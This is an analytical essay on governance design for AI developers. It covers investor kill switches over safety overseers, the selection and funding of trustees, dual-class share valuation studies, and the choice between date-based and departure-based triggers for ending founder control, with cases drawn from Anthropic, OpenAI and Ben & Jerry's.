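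In 2025 Unilever moved its ice cream brands into a separate company, Magnum. Magnum changed Ben & Jerry's bylaws to limit independent directors to nine years, including years already served. This disqualified the chair, Anuradha Mittal, and two others. The rest resigned rather than sign Magnum's code of conduct. CFO Brew (2026) reports that Magnum accused Mittal of serious misconduct, and that the co-founder Ben Cohen accused Magnum of destroying the social mission it claimed to be enhancing. In early 2026 the former directors asked a court to let them challenge the bylaw changes.

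An AI developer could avoid a veto in the same way. Overseers might be able to block a model's release but not the sale of its weights (the numbers that make up the trained system) to a company that would release it. A veto on an action should therefore also cover selling, licensing or transferring whatever someone else would need to take that action.

### Should investors be able to remove the overseers?

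Most critics of these arrangements expect overseers to do too little, but Fried and Reiter argue that they may also do too much. A company can reward managers for profit, but nobody can measure a benefit to humanity well enough to pay overseers by results. If overseers also choose their own successors, nobody outside the group can dismiss them. They may then harm both investors and their own mission, which Fried and Reiter call "Ben & Jerry's risk". In the Ben & Jerry's case, Zinger ended up with stronger rights than before. At OpenAI, Altman is still in charge, most of the directors who dismissed him have gone, and Sutskever and Murati have left to found competitors.

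Fried and Reiter's remedy is a "kill switch", which lets a supermajority of investors end the arrangement. Anthropic's lawyers call this kind of power a failsafe. It would work mainly by deterrence. Fried told Gioino that overseers could still push a company in a safer direction, but "they can't go too far". Fried and Reiter doubt that a large majority of investors would strongly oppose overseers who were protecting humanity from a real danger. Even investors who strongly opposed them might not use the kill switch, for fear of public criticism or government intervention.

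This is not very reassuring, because overseers matter most when the danger is uncertain. Managers would probably stop without being told if everyone could see that a model was dangerous. But investors may sincerely believe that the overseers are being unreasonable if the evidence is ambiguous, a delay would cost billions and a rival is about to release something similar. Overseers who expect to lose their positions are likely to compromise, and outsiders may never find out, because the threat can work without anyone using the kill switch. The switch would add to the pressure that already comes from staff and suppliers with a stake in profits.

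Fried and Reiter accept part of this objection. They write that a kill switch makes overseers more likely to do too little, and they do not claim to know whether society is better off if OpenAI's overseers are beyond investors' reach. Their evidence comes from three companies, the only ones they could find with both profit-seeking investors and overseers whose mission conflicts sharply with profit.

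| | Ben & Jerry's | OpenAI in 2023 | Anthropic before its listing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Could overseers replace the chief executive? | No | Yes | Only through directors they chose |
| Could investors legally remove the overseers? | No | No | Probably, by a supermajority |
| Time from taking on investors and overseers to open conflict | 21 years | 4 years | No open conflict in 3 years |
| Who defeated the overseers? | The owner | Staff and Microsoft | Nobody |

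Three companies are too few to show that a kill switch makes the difference, especially as they also differ in age, product and the overseers' other powers. Fried and Reiter leave out companies such as Hershey and Novo Nordisk, whose controlling trust or foundation relies on the company's profits to pay for a school or medical research. Excluding them is reasonable because those overseers seldom have a reason to sacrifice profit, but it leaves very few cases to generalize from. Fried and Reiter also disclose that Fried was an expert witness in a confidential arbitration connected to one of the disputes. Fried acknowledged to Gioino that Anthropic's arrangement is untested.

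Both of the defeated boards could be removed in practice. People with no legal right to remove OpenAI's directors forced them out within a week, and Ben & Jerry's directors lost their seats through a contested change to the bylaws. The two cases are therefore better evidence of the damage done by a fight without an agreed procedure than of how overseers who were secure in their seats would behave. That damage is a good reason to have a removal procedure, but it doesn't follow that investors should control it.

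Investors may no longer control the kill switch at Anthropic. In May 2026, Fried and Reiter expected a share sale to dilute the founders and make the kill switch easier for other investors to use. Instead, the listing gave the founders a special share, and Wise (2026) points out in *Anthropic IPO Live* that no one will be able to outvote them.

A kill switch combines the power to dismiss particular people with the power to abolish their positions. A designer could give investors only the first. Since 2025, holders of two-thirds of the votes outside OpenAI's foundation have been able to remove up to a third of the company's directors in any year, but the foundation chooses the replacements. Fried and Reiter think this power is weak. For safety, it looks like a sensible compromise, because investors can remove someone reckless but can't choose a more compliant replacement. A designer could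 also delay any removal by several months, so that investors couldn't use it to get a model released just after the overseers had blocked it.

### Selecting and supporting the overseers

Overseers should have no shares or options in the company and no prospect of working for it later, but this rule covers only one kind of dependence. OpenAI once classed Altman as an independent director, barred from any financial interest in the company, although he was its chief executive. Loyalty to another cause can also affect an overseer's independence. Mittal was a trustee of the Ben & Jerry's Foundation, which gave money to a nonprofit she ran. This does not show that her decisions were improper, but candidates should disclose such ties and, if appointed, stand aside from decisions that involve them.

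A body of overseers needs both experts in AI safety and people with general experience of governance, but the balance between them is harder to settle. Anthropic originally described its trustees as having expertise in fields including AI safety and national security. When it announced the appointment of Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar in January 2026, the trust's chair praised his background in law, governance and international affairs. By the time the company filed to go public, none of the trustees had made a career in AI safety, so they depended on others to judge technical evidence. Technical knowledge is not enough either. OpenAI's board in 2023 included the company's own chief scientist and an outside AI researcher, and it still could not win the staff's support. The body should have at least two safety specialists, so that one resignation does not leave it with none.

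Letting overseers choose their own successors keeps the company from picking them, but then nobody can correct a run of bad choices. Mittal became chair 18 years after the agreement that gave Ben & Jerry's board its powers. Fried advises designers to "imagine successors who are not as congenial" as the people there now. Leaving the choice to the chief executive would be worse, and Gioino writes that Altman himself selected OpenAI's present board. Outside bodies, such as a scientific academy, could instead fill some of the seats. The founding documents should also set term limits, so that a later owner has less excuse to impose them in the middle of a dispute, as Magnum did.

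Anthropic's one-year terms for trustees are probably too short. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* cites research suggesting that companies owned by foundations flourish when the foundation's directors see themselves as "virtual owners", and doubts that trustees with one-year terms will. Research on such companies has mostly measured commercial success, so it is only weak evidence about safety. But trustees need their colleagues' votes every year, and those colleagues consult the company first, which gives trustees a reason to avoid a fight with it. Staggered terms of four or five years would reduce that pressure without letting anyone stay indefinitely.

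Overseers also need staff and money that the company cannot withhold. Fried and Reiter understand that Anthropic's trust is entitled to a modest sum for its expenses. Ben & Jerry's independent directors alleged in 2022 that Unilever had refused to pay them while they were suing it. In 2025 Unilever also stopped funding the Ben & Jerry's Foundation, which had been receiving about $5 million a year, saying that its trustees had resisted oversight. A lump sum, paid into a separate account before the first seat changes hands, would be much harder for a company to use as leverage. It should cover a few technical staff, independent lawyers and outside tests of the company's models, and be available early enough for overseers to practise using these resources before they hold a majority.

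## How long founder control pays off in dual-class companies

The designer of a transfer has to decide how long the founders should keep control. Too few AI developers have carried out a transfer to study this directly. The closest evidence comes from decades of data on dual-class companies, where founders hold extra votes. On average, investors value these companies more highly than similar single-class companies for roughly the first five years after listing. The advantage then disappears, and one large study finds a discount from about the seventh year.

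### Why the benefits might run out

Bebchuk and Kastiel argue for a time limit on founder control because two things change as a company ages. The founder's vision and skills become less valuable once the founder has carried out the original plan or the market has changed. Founders also usually sell shares but keep their votes. Finance researchers use the term "wedge" for the gap between a shareholder's percentage of the votes and percentage of the equity. A founder with 60% of the votes and 10% of the equity has a wedge of 50 percentage points, and loses only ten cents of every dollar the company wastes on the founder's behalf.

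Founders have little reason to correct this themselves. Suppose that equal voting rights would raise a company's value by $1 billion and that the founder owns 10% of it. The founder would gain $100 million, but would refuse the change if staying in control were worth $150 million to them in status, pay and freedom to pursue favourite projects. Economists call these rewards the private benefits of control. In general, a founder who owns a fraction *α* of the company will give up control only if *α* × *ΔV* is greater than *B*, where *ΔV* is the rise in the company's value and *B* is the value of the private benefits. Selling shares reduces *α*, so founders who sell become less willing to give up control while their control costs other shareholders more.

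### Companies followed from their listing

Cremers, Lauterbach and Pajuste (2022), in *The Life-Cycle of Dual Class Firm Valuation*, tested this prediction on American companies that listed between 1980 and 2019. They measured value with Tobin's Q, which is roughly a company's market value divided by the value of its assets in its accounts (their book value). To estimate the market value, they took the book value of the assets, replaced the book value of the common stock with its market value, and subtracted deferred taxes.

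The study paired 563 dual-class companies with single-class companies. Each match was in the same industry, had listed within two years of the dual-class company, and had between half and twice its assets. If several companies qualified, the match was the one with the most similar return on assets. Another 132 dual-class companies had no match, mostly because they were too large.

| Financial year-end after listing | Dual-class companies left | Average Q, dual-class | Average Q, single-class | Difference |
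|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 559 | 3.20 | 2.81 | +0.39 |
| 2 | 531 | 2.68 | 2.40 | +0.28 |
| 3 | 467 | 2.40 | 2.22 | +0.18 |
| 4 | 402 | 2.27 | 2.09 | +0.18 |
| 5 | 341 | 2.10 | 2.10 | 0.00 |
| 6 | 287 | 2.00 | 2.01 | −0.01 |
| 7 | 255 | 1.76 | 2.06 | −0.30 |
| 8 | 224 | 1.69 | 1.97 | −0.28 |
| 9 and later | 204 | 1.72 | 1.89 | −0.17 |

Dual-class companies started with a 14% premium and had lost it by the fifth year-end. In these simple averages, the premium is clearly larger than chance would produce only in the first two years, and the gap from year nine onwards could be chance. The pattern is firmer after adjusting for size, profitability, research spending and other differences. The premium is then 0.32 at the first year-end, and a discount of 0.23 appears from the ninth.

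Cremers and colleagues conclude that the discount begins seven to nine years after listing. In an earlier draft, which used data to 2015, the premium became insignificant after about six years. Two of their three further checks showed no discount until year nine, so seven years is the early end of the range their data support.

Founders seem to account for much of the early premium. Among companies that listed from 1995 onwards, dual-class companies with a founder still in a top job had a Q about 0.70 higher at the first year-end than single-class companies without one. Single-class companies led by founders had almost no premium. The benefit came mainly from companies with founders aged 49 or under, but by years seven and eight, the relative value of those companies had dropped more than three times as far as that of companies with older founders.

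The wedge grew, as Bebchuk and Kastiel expected, from an average of 14.7 points at the first year-end to 22.7 points at the eighth. Google's founders reduced their equity from 26.3% in 2005 to 11.3% in 2018, while their share of the votes fell only from 55.6% to 51.1%. By years seven and eight, companies whose wedge had grown had lost about 0.5 of Q relative to single-class companies. The other dual-class companies had lost about 0.2, which could be due to chance.

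Few founders gave up their extra votes voluntarily. Only 124 of the 695 dual-class companies in the full sample, or 18%, switched to equal votes within nine years. The rate of switching peaked four to six years after listing and then declined.

### Companies that changed their voting rules

Matching cannot remove differences that researchers don't see. Investors may let founders keep extra votes because a company already looks exceptional, and its premium may then fade because exceptional companies tend to become more ordinary. Cremers and colleagues acknowledge that most of their results fit this explanation too.

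*The Dynamic Trade-Off of Dual-Class Shares* (Kim, Levit and Michaely, 2026) follows companies through changes in their voting rules. Its data run from 1971 to 2022 and cover 1,151 companies that had dual-class shares at some point. It examines 186 recapitalizations, in which a single-class company adopted unequal votes, and 224 unifications, in which a dual-class company moved to one vote per share.

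Kim and colleagues used difference-in-differences, which here compares the change in Q at companies that recapitalized with the change over the same period at companies that kept their old rules. If Q rises from 1.5 to 1.8 in the first group and from 1.5 to 1.6 in the second, the estimated effect is 0.3 − 0.1, or 0.2. This estimate is reliable only if Q would have changed by the same amount in both groups without the recapitalizations. Kim and colleagues looked at the five years before each recapitalization and found no sign that the groups were already diverging.

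In the year of a recapitalization, Q rose by 0.21 relative to companies that stayed single-class. It stayed higher for five years and began to fall in the sixth, and by about the tenth the gap had almost disappeared. These ten years start when founders gain extra votes, which may be long after listing, so they are not directly comparable with the seven to nine years in the matched pairs. Still, the two methods broadly agree despite their different starting points, which is good evidence that the early benefit is temporary.

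Share price reactions to recapitalization announcements show a similar pattern. Shares of companies that had been public for twelve years or less gained 2.9% more than the market over about a week. Shares of older companies did 3.5 points worse, a small loss relative to the market. This test covers only 116 announcements, but it avoids the accounting problems of Tobin's Q.

A New York Stock Exchange rule also provides some evidence. The exchange barred dual-class shares until 1986, although its rivals allowed them. Kim and colleagues compared 22 companies that recapitalized with dual-class shares on the rival exchanges with similar New York companies that could not. Within three years, Q rose by about 0.28 more at the companies that recapitalized. The sample is tiny and comes from a period of frequent hostile takeovers, but the New York companies had not simply chosen to keep equal votes.

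Innovation followed a different course from value. Citations to a company's patents increased after a recapitalization and stayed higher, mainly because companies without cited patents began to produce some. Citations fell after a unification. By contrast, *Sticking around Too Long?* (Kim and Michaely, 2019) used voting data for 1971 to 2015 and found that mature dual-class companies were less innovative than single-class ones. The 2026 paper replaces that work, and its result deserves more weight because it compares companies before and after a change. Patents are an incomplete measure of innovation in both papers because companies keep many inventions secret.

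Kim and colleagues explain the results with a model in which a founder works hardest at the start and takes more for themselves later. With equal votes, shareholders can dismiss the founder once the hard work is done, so a founder who expects this puts in less effort. Extra votes remove the fear of dismissal, but they also let the founder divert a growing share of the company's cash. After *t* years that share is *φ*(1 − *e*^(−*τt*)), where *φ* is the most the founder can ever take and *τ* is the speed at which the founder becomes entrenched. Shareholders receive higher payouts under founder control as long as

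*x*₁ × [1 − *φ*(1 − *e*^(−*τt*))] > *x*₀,

where *x*₁ is the founder's effort with extra votes and *x*₀ is the effort without them. As an invented example, suppose that extra votes raise effort by 20%, *φ* is 30% and *τ* is 0.1. Payouts are then higher for about eight years. If the founder becomes entrenched twice as fast, they are higher for only four. Share prices would turn earlier than payouts, because investors look ahead. The best date therefore varies a great deal with the founder and the business, and an average of seven or ten years hides this.

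The price of votes supports the assumption that founders take more over time. In 114 companies where both share classes traded, investors paid an average premium of 5.1% for voting power. The premium was 9.6 percentage points higher in the oldest quarter of companies than in the youngest.

The two studies found different effects on company value when founder control ends. Cremers and colleagues found that Tobin's Q rose by an average of 0.14 in the year a company unified its share classes. Kim and colleagues found that Q fell at first, relative to companies that stayed dual-class, and recovered after about five years. The Kim study is the better test because it has a comparison group. It suggests that investors may lose some value for a while when a founder gives up control, especially in a young company.

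They also found that unification had no noticeable effect on value in companies with a sunset provision. They suspect that founders who know their control will end put less into the company from the beginning, so less is lost when that control ends. But investors who know the date can also adjust the share price in advance, in which case the price would change little at unification.

### Rare winners and doubtful measurements

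Sharfman objects that averages obscure the few companies that matter most to investors. He relies on the finance professor Hendrik Bessembinder's finding that the best-performing 4% of listed companies account for the whole net gain of the US stock market over Treasury bills since 1926. Four of the fifty companies that created the most wealth had dual-class shares with no time limit: Alphabet, Facebook, Berkshire Hathaway and Comcast. Sharfman would accept founders keeping control too long at many companies to avoid ending it too early at one like these.

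His main example is Facebook's purchase of Instagram in 2012. Mark Zuckerberg agreed to pay about $1 billion without telling the board. Facebook listed a month later, and its shares then fell by 54% in four months. A founder with less secure control might have come under pressure to prove quickly that the deal would pay. By 2019, Instagram's estimated value was more than $100 billion.

It is hard to rebut Sharfman with the statistical studies, because both teams limited the influence of extreme values of Q. This is normal practice and stops a few unusual companies from distorting an average, but it also reduces the weight of the rare winners he cares about. His own evidence is not strong either, because he picks successful companies and does not count founders who used the same protection to persist with bad ideas. He also does not show that Alphabet or Comcast would have done worse with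 a time limit. When Meta, Facebook's parent company, lost value in 2022, ten years after it listed, investors blamed Zuckerberg's control.

Other critics doubt the measurements. The legal scholar Bobby Reddy called for a reassessment of the American evidence in *More Than Meets the Eye*, a 2020 post on the CLS Blue Sky Blog. Tobin's Q is an obvious target. A company can have a high Q because it is well run, because investors are too excited about it, or because its accounts leave out much of the value of its software, research and skilled staff. The last problem would be severe at an AI developer, whose trained models and researchers' knowledge may be worth far more than its recorded assets. Cremers and colleagues repeated their analysis with a measure that includes estimates of intangible assets and found the same general pattern. Fisch and Davidoff Solomon still judged the research as a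 whole inconclusive in *Dual Class Stock* (2023), though they wrote before the 2026 study appeared.

Another measure is the return to people who buy the shares. Ritter (2026), in *Initial Public Offerings*, calculated this return over the first three years after listing, starting from the first day's closing price.

| Companies listed 1980–2024 | Number | Average three-year return | Return minus that of similar listed companies |
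|---|---|---|---|
| Technology, dual-class | 309 | 42.7% | +18.6 points |
| Technology, single-class | 3,025 | 19.7% | −2.4 points |
| Other, dual-class | 615 | 22.9% | −12.1 points |
| Other, single-class | 5,304 | 17.0% | −13.8 points |

Dual-class technology companies did much better than other new listings, while outside technology the voting structure made little difference after the adjustment. This fits the idea that founder control helps most where a founder's vision is unusual, but founders of the companies with the best prospects may also have been better able to insist on extra votes. Three years is also too short to show whether the advantage lasts.

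By Ritter's counts, half of the 324 dual-class technology listings since 1980 took place from 2015 onwards. The data of Cremers and colleagues end in 2019, so a company had to list by 2013 to reach its seventh year-end in their sample. By then, only about a quarter of all dual-class listings had been in technology. The evidence for the late discount therefore comes mostly from other industries, and nobody yet knows whether recent founder-led technology companies will develop the same discount.

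### From shareholder value to safety

These studies all measure what founder control is worth to shareholders. A founder who delays a profitable model for six months of testing may lower the share price, and Tobin's Q would fall just as it would if the money had been wasted. A reckless release that made money would count in the founder's favour. Kim and colleagues even give a founder's "altruistic preferences" as an example of a private benefit. The lasting rise in patents isn't reassuring either, since more innovation at an AI developer may bring dangerous capabilities sooner.

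Shareholders can lose only what they invested, while their gains have no limit, so it makes sense for them to tolerate many disappointing founders for the sake of one company like Alphabet. With dangerous technology, the rare outcome that matters most may be a disaster. Sharfman's argument about rare outcomes then favours limiting a founder's power early, even if most founders would have used it well.

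A little research looks at effects on outsiders. Fisch and Davidoff Solomon give the New York Times Company as an example of extra votes protecting a mission. It listed in 1967 with high-vote shares in a family trust, which kept the Sulzberger family in control. But they also cite evidence that dual-class companies do worse on some environmental and social measures, though this is far from evidence about AI safety. Battocletti, Enriques and Romano would limit dual-class stock in companies that can cause large, systemic harm to society, which could well include AI developers.

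Unification also differs in that it gives control to ordinary shareholders rather than safety overseers. A late discount shows that shareholders might do better without the founder in charge, but not whether a trust would be better than the founder at preventing harm.

These companies also didn't adopt founder control at random. Difference-in-differences removes lasting differences between companies, but a founder may choose to recapitalize just before good news that outsiders can't foresee. Selection bias would be at least as serious in AI. Founders who volunteer for a phased transfer probably care more about safety than those who refuse, so their conduct would be a poor guide to what happens when a government or an investor requires one.

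Most of the studies count years from listing, so their dates also need converting to company age. The median dual-class company in the matched sample was ten years old when it listed, so its seventh year as a public company came about 17 years after its founding. Anthropic listed about five years after its founding, so it would reach seven years from listing in November 2033 and 17 years from founding in 2038. Its transfer to the trust was complete two years before it listed, and none of this research covers transfers in private companies.

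The dual-class companies in the pairs were also typically much smaller than Anthropic. Their median assets were $182 million at the first year-end, while Anthropic's share sale raised more than $81 billion. The early benefit may also be weaker in AI. Kim and colleagues found effects on value mainly in industries whose equipment and workers are hard to use elsewhere, but many companies want AI chips and researchers. Microsoft, for example, offered to hire OpenAI's staff in 2023.

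Anthropic's founders also began with an unusually large wedge. Lichtenberg reports that each of the seven owned about 240 million ordinary shares, and that a block of 846.8 million shares was about 5% of the company. So the founders together owned about 10% of the equity and held 50.1% of the general vote, a wedge of about 40 points. Google's founders reached a wedge that large only after their company had been listed for about ten years. If Anthropic's founders keep their promise to give away 80% of their shares, their stake will fall to about 2% and the wedge will grow to 48 points.

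A founder's small financial stake is a warning sign for shareholders, but it may be an advantage for safety because the founder has less to gain from rushing out a model. Founders who give away their stock might still care about its price for the sake of the charities that receive it, and giving away money doesn't make status or power less appealing. Anthropic's founders also elect only three of seven directors, so they have less control than most of the founders in these studies.

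### What a designer can infer about timing

Founders of dual-class companies seldom give up control unless they have to. Of the findings on these companies, this one applies best to AI developers, because it depends on founders' incentives and not on whether a high share price is good for the world. It strengthens the case for writing the end of founder control into the charter at the start, while the founders still need something from investors or the public.

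A designer can also use the studies to judge commercial objections to a transfer of control. Seven to ten years after listing, the average company no longer gains value from founder control. Founders who want to keep control longer should have to explain why their company is an exception. Some companies are exceptions, and Berkshire Hathaway may have been one, but most founders probably believe that theirs is.

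None of this supports leaving an AI developer's founders in sole control for seven years. Nobody has measured how safe founder control is in its early years, and AI capabilities can change more in two years than most companies' products do in ten. Anthropic's four-year backstop was shorter than the period in which founder control usually benefits shareholders, which was reasonable given the possible harm to everyone else. An earlier transfer may leave shareholders with less value, and a designer should tell them so.

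The early premium is not a reason to keep overseers off the board either. The studies compare companies with unequal and equal voting rights, so they don't measure the effect of a founder giving up one or two board seats while keeping most of the power. Founders could probably keep much of their freedom to pursue an unusual plan under that arrangement.

A fixed date for ending founder control may also change how founders behave before it arrives. A founder who expects to lose control in year seven might invest less in the company from the start, as Kim and colleagues suspect, or might rush to release a favourite project in year six. Giving overseers a veto over releases well before they receive a board majority would reduce the risk of a rushed release, but it would not help keep the founder committed to the company.

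## Triggers set by a date or by a founder's departure

A charter can end founder control on a fixed date or when the founders leave. Most of the experience with both triggers comes from the sunset provisions of dual-class companies. These provisions transfer control to other shareholders, but the drafting problems are much the same whoever receives it. For example, a charter that ends control "when the founder leaves" has to define "founder" and "leaves".

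### Which triggers companies use

Winden (2018), in *Sunrise, Sunset*, sorted the sunset provisions of 139 American dual-class companies by what triggers them. Some companies had several provisions, so the counts overlap.

| Kind of sunset | What ends the extra votes | Companies |
|---|---|---|
| Time | A set number of years pass, usually counted from listing | 25 |
| Dilution | High-vote shares fall below a set fraction of all shares | 48 |
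| Divestment | The founder sells a set part of the original holding, or few high-vote shares remain | 19 |
| Death or incapacity | The holder dies or becomes unable to act | 48 |
| Separation | The founder stops running the company | 3 |
| Transfer | The shares pass to someone the charter does not allow | 70 of the 84 that listed after Google |

Dilution and divestment depend on ownership, so they belong with the financial triggers.

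Winden judged that 74 of the companies, or 53%, had no sunset that would work in practice. Most of the 74 had no sunset at all, and the rest had thresholds too low to matter or exceptions for the founder's family. Only 3% of the companies that listed before 2010 had a date trigger, compared with 35% of those that listed from 2010 to 2017. These triggers took effect after 5 to 28 years, most commonly 10.

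Jenkins's *Dual Class* (2025) quotes a newer count by Minerva Analytics, a firm that advises shareholders on voting. Of 259 American companies with unequal votes, nearly four-fifths had some kind of sunset, but only 24 had one based on time. Six of those met the seven-year limit recommended by the Council of Institutional Investors, a group of pension funds and other large shareholders. The longest ran for fifty years. Minerva found sunsets to be much more common than Winden did, probably because it included provisions that he would have dismissed as ineffective. Such counts also miss date triggers that have already fired, because those companies then have only one class of stock.

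Winden found that death and transfer provisions tended to follow the law firm's usual model, while founders and their boards seemed to have more say over time limits. So a designer who accepts a standard departure clause may be getting one that lawyers wrote for another company's founders.

### The case against a fixed date

Fisch and Solomon (2019), in *The Problem of Sunsets*, argue that regulators and stock exchanges should not force companies to adopt date triggers. They found no sign that companies chose their dates to suit their founders or their business. Workday, a software company, listed in 2012 with a twenty-year limit, which will expire when its founders are 91 and 66. Other companies chose three, five, seven or twelve years. A founder with a bad plan can do a lot of damage in five years, while the founders of Google still seemed to be adding value after fourteen. Some research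 finds that the benefit of founder control fades about six years after listing, but that figure is an average and doesn't establish the right date for a particular company.

Transferring control of an AI developer too late is worse than transferring it too early, because the founders may already have made an irreversible decision. Uncertainty about the right date is therefore a reason to set an earlier one, provided the overseers are ready, rather than to set none.

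Fisch and Solomon also worry about how founders will behave as they approach the date, which the law professor John Coffee calls a "sharp cliff". A founder who is about to lose control has a reason to use it while it lasts, by selling the company at a premium, taking excessive risks or putting the best new ideas into another business. The last would be especially harmful at an AI developer, because a founder could take the leading researchers to a new company where the overseers have no power.

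Transferring control in steps makes the sudden shift in power smaller but does not remove it. On a board of seven, the overseers gain a majority only with their fourth seat, so the founders have much more reason to resist that seat than the third. The overseers therefore most need advance notice of large transactions and new contracts in the months before they gain the fourth seat.

Some investor groups would make dates more flexible by letting ordinary shareholders vote to extend founder control. The Council of Institutional Investors would allow extensions of up to seven years at a time. Fisch and Solomon doubt that these votes would be fair, because the voters gain control by refusing. They also point out that founders get extra votes because outsiders may misjudge the founders' plans, and that outsiders may judge them no better seven years later. Safety overseers would have a similar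 conflict of interest if a charter let them decide whether to postpone their own increase in power. A designer who wants to allow extensions should give the decision to someone who gains no power either way.

### Tying the transfer to the founder

Fisch and Solomon prefer triggers that fire when the original reason for founder control is gone, such as when the founder dies, becomes incapacitated, leaves or passes the shares to someone else. Their main example is Sumner Redstone, who controlled the media companies CBS and Viacom. At 95, he was reportedly unable to speak coherently, but his votes still decided who ran both companies. His daughter and the two boards fought over those votes, and both chief executives eventually left. Fisch and Solomon would still let companies and investors choose the trigger, because there is little experience with any kind of trigger.

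Moore's *Designing Dual Class Sunsets* (2020) makes a stronger case for this approach. He would end extra votes when the original holder dies, becomes incapacitated, retires from the board or transfers the shares to anyone else, unless independent shareholders vote to keep them. He accepts that a date is simpler, but thinks it too crude for a business judgement. His trigger cannot interrupt a founder who is still in charge. It takes effect when the company is changing direction anyway, so it should cause little extra disruption. It also gives founders no deadline to beat, whereas a founder facing a fixed date may sell early, while control can still fetch a good price.

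These arguments are good if the aim is to protect a founder's long-term plan, but much weaker if it is to protect the public from the founder's mistakes. Under Moore's rule, a founder who stays on the board and keeps the shares can remain in control for life, however powerful the company's AI becomes. The rule may encourage founders to stay when they ought to retire, because they and their allies would lose control if they left. A founder's sudden death could also bring in new overseers just when the company has lost the person who knew it best.

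Transfer triggers can also fail when founders hold their votes through a holding company. A founder can leave that company without the company transferring any high-vote shares, so the trigger would not fire. The charter has to refer to the people who own or control the holding company.

### How long a departure trigger might take

Anthropic's Class F share, which lapses once fewer than three of the seven founders have remained in their joint company for 90 days, makes a useful example. Suppose that each founder leaves at a constant yearly rate *r*, whatever the others do. With seven founders, departures occur at a combined rate of 7*r*, so the average wait for the first is 1/(7*r*). Six founders then remain, and the average wait for the next departure is 1/(6*r*). The fifth departure reduces the group from three to two and fires the trigger. The expected wait is therefore

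(1/7 + 1/6 + 1/5 + 1/4 + 1/3) / *r*, or about 1.09/*r*.

At a departure rate of 5% a year, this comes to about 22 years, and at 10% to about 11. The 90 days make little difference. The number of founders who must remain matters much more:

| The trigger fires when | Average wait at 5% a year | Average wait at 10% a year | Chance within four years at 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| The first founder leaves | 2.9 years | 1.4 years | 94% |
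| Fewer than four remain | 15 years | 7.6 years | 17% |
| Fewer than three remain | 22 years | 11 years | 4% |
| None remain | 52 years | 26 years | Less than 0.1% |

The rates are assumptions, and nobody can estimate them well from seven people. Real rates might rise after a share sale makes the founders rich, and would rise as they grow old. Even at 10% a year, a rule like Anthropic's is unlikely to take effect within the four years the company originally allowed for its trust to gain a board majority.

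A group threshold also concentrates power in the remaining founders before the arrangement ends. As Wise points out, any four of the seven can now direct the founders' joint vote. If only three remained, two would be enough. At a 5% departure rate, the group would stay at three members for an average of 6.7 years before the next departure ended the arrangement. A designer could avoid this by reducing the group's votes each time a founder leaves.

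### When founders leave together

Founders are unlikely to decide independently whether to leave. They may quarrel over the same safety decision or follow one another to a new company, and two of Anthropic's seven founders are siblings.

If each founder leaves independently at a rate of 5% a year, a trigger set at five departures from the original seven has an expected wait of 22 years and a 0.3% chance of firing within four years. Adding a 2% yearly chance of a crisis that makes at least five leave at once cuts the expected wait to about 17 years and raises the four-year chance to about 8%. Linked departures make a sudden early transfer much more likely, and the overseers would have to take over during the crisis that caused it.

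Tying a transfer to founders' departures can also delay it. Once only three founders remain, any one of them can end the group's control by leaving, so if one wants to leave, the other two have a strong reason to persuade that founder to stay. The founder could ask for a lot in return, such as support for a favourite project. If membership takes little effort, the founder may agree to remain in name only.

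### What counts as leaving

A founder can stop being chief executive, stop working full time, leave the board or give up their votes, and these events may happen years apart. The trigger's wording determines which of these events activates it. Mark Pincus, the founder of the games company Zynga, had shares with seventy votes each. After stepping down as chief executive, he became non-executive chairman and voluntarily gave up his extra votes. Moore's trigger would not have required this, because Pincus was still on the board.

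The three separation provisions that Winden found also differ. The investment bank Moelis & Company ties its founder's extra votes to his employment agreement. He loses them if he is convicted of certain serious crimes, or if the company ends the agreement because he has become incapacitated or has broken his promise to devote most of his working time to the business. At the car-shopping site CarGurus and the investment firm Hamilton Lane, the extra votes end only when the founders voluntarily give up every job and board seat, so a founder could keep them by remaining a director and doing very little.

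Under Anthropic's test, as Lichtenberg describes it, a founder counts if they belong to the founders' company, whether or not they work at Anthropic. Unless that company expels members who stop working on AI, a founder could retire and still count towards the three. It would be safer to require both membership and substantial work at the developer, and to have someone outside the founding group check this every year.

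Dismissal is harder to handle. If it counts as a departure, overseers who already control the board can gain more power by dismissing founders. If it doesn't count, a dismissed founder keeps the votes and can use them to fight the decision. Under a compromise Facebook proposed in 2016, Mark Zuckerberg would have lost his extra votes if he resigned or the company dismissed him for serious and deliberate misconduct. He would have had sixty days' notice and a hearing before the independent directors. Facebook withdrew the plan after shareholders sued over the new non-voting stock that came with it.

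A waiting period helps distinguish a permanent departure from a temporary one, such as Sam Altman's few days out of OpenAI in 2023. But it also gives a dismissed founder time to organize a return. The charter could suspend the founder's extra votes during the wait and restore them if the founder comes back.

At an AI developer, a founder should count as incapacitated when they can't carry out their actual duties, and an independent doctor should decide whether that is so. Fisch and Solomon quote a stricter test used by the ride-hailing company Lyft, under which a founder must be unable to do "any substantial gainful activity" because of a condition that will probably be fatal or last at least a year. Someone could be far too ill to run a company and still not meet that test.

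Death is easier to establish, but Winden found loopholes in provisions that depend on it. Some provisions ended extra votes only on shares the founder still held at death, so a founder could transfer the shares to a family trust beforehand to preserve those votes. Google's 2004 charter prevented founders from passing high-vote shares to relatives. Facebook's 2012 charter allowed it and let relatives keep the extra votes after the founder's death.

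The expected wait also depends on who counts as a founder. Ben Mann has worked at Anthropic since January 2021 but is not one of the seven. Dina (2026), in *Ben Mann is missing from the seven founders who will control Anthropic*, reports that the company still considers it fair to call him a co-founder. Adding an eighth member without changing the threshold would lengthen the expected wait by 1/(8*r*), or two and a half years at a 5% departure rate. The charter should list the founders by name and not let them add others later.

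### What a date does better

A date avoids nearly all of these disputes because it doesn't depend on a doctor's opinion, an employment record or a ruling on misconduct. Founders also cannot prevent it from arriving by staying on. The high-vote shares of the discount site Groupon became ordinary shares on 31 October 2016, and those of the chip company MaxLinear did so on 29 March 2017. Winden found only four companies where a date trigger had taken effect, which is enough to show that the mechanism works but too few to show how companies fare afterwards.

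Everyone can also prepare for a date, so overseers can recruit directors in advance, and investors and suppliers signing long contracts know who will be in charge. A founder's departure may come without warning, which is why many recent charters let the founder's extra votes continue for nine months after death. An AI developer could use a similar delay to give the overseers time to find directors, as long as the founder's heirs could not use the votes in the meantime.

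A date's main weakness is that people can agree to change it. Minerva Analytics' *The Dual-Class Debate* (2025) describes how the advertising company The Trade Desk and the payments company Wise won approval for longer founder control by combining it with unrelated proposals. In *Extending Dual Class Stock* (2023), Berger, Fisch and Solomon argue that the original charter should state the conditions for any extension, so that investors know them before they buy.

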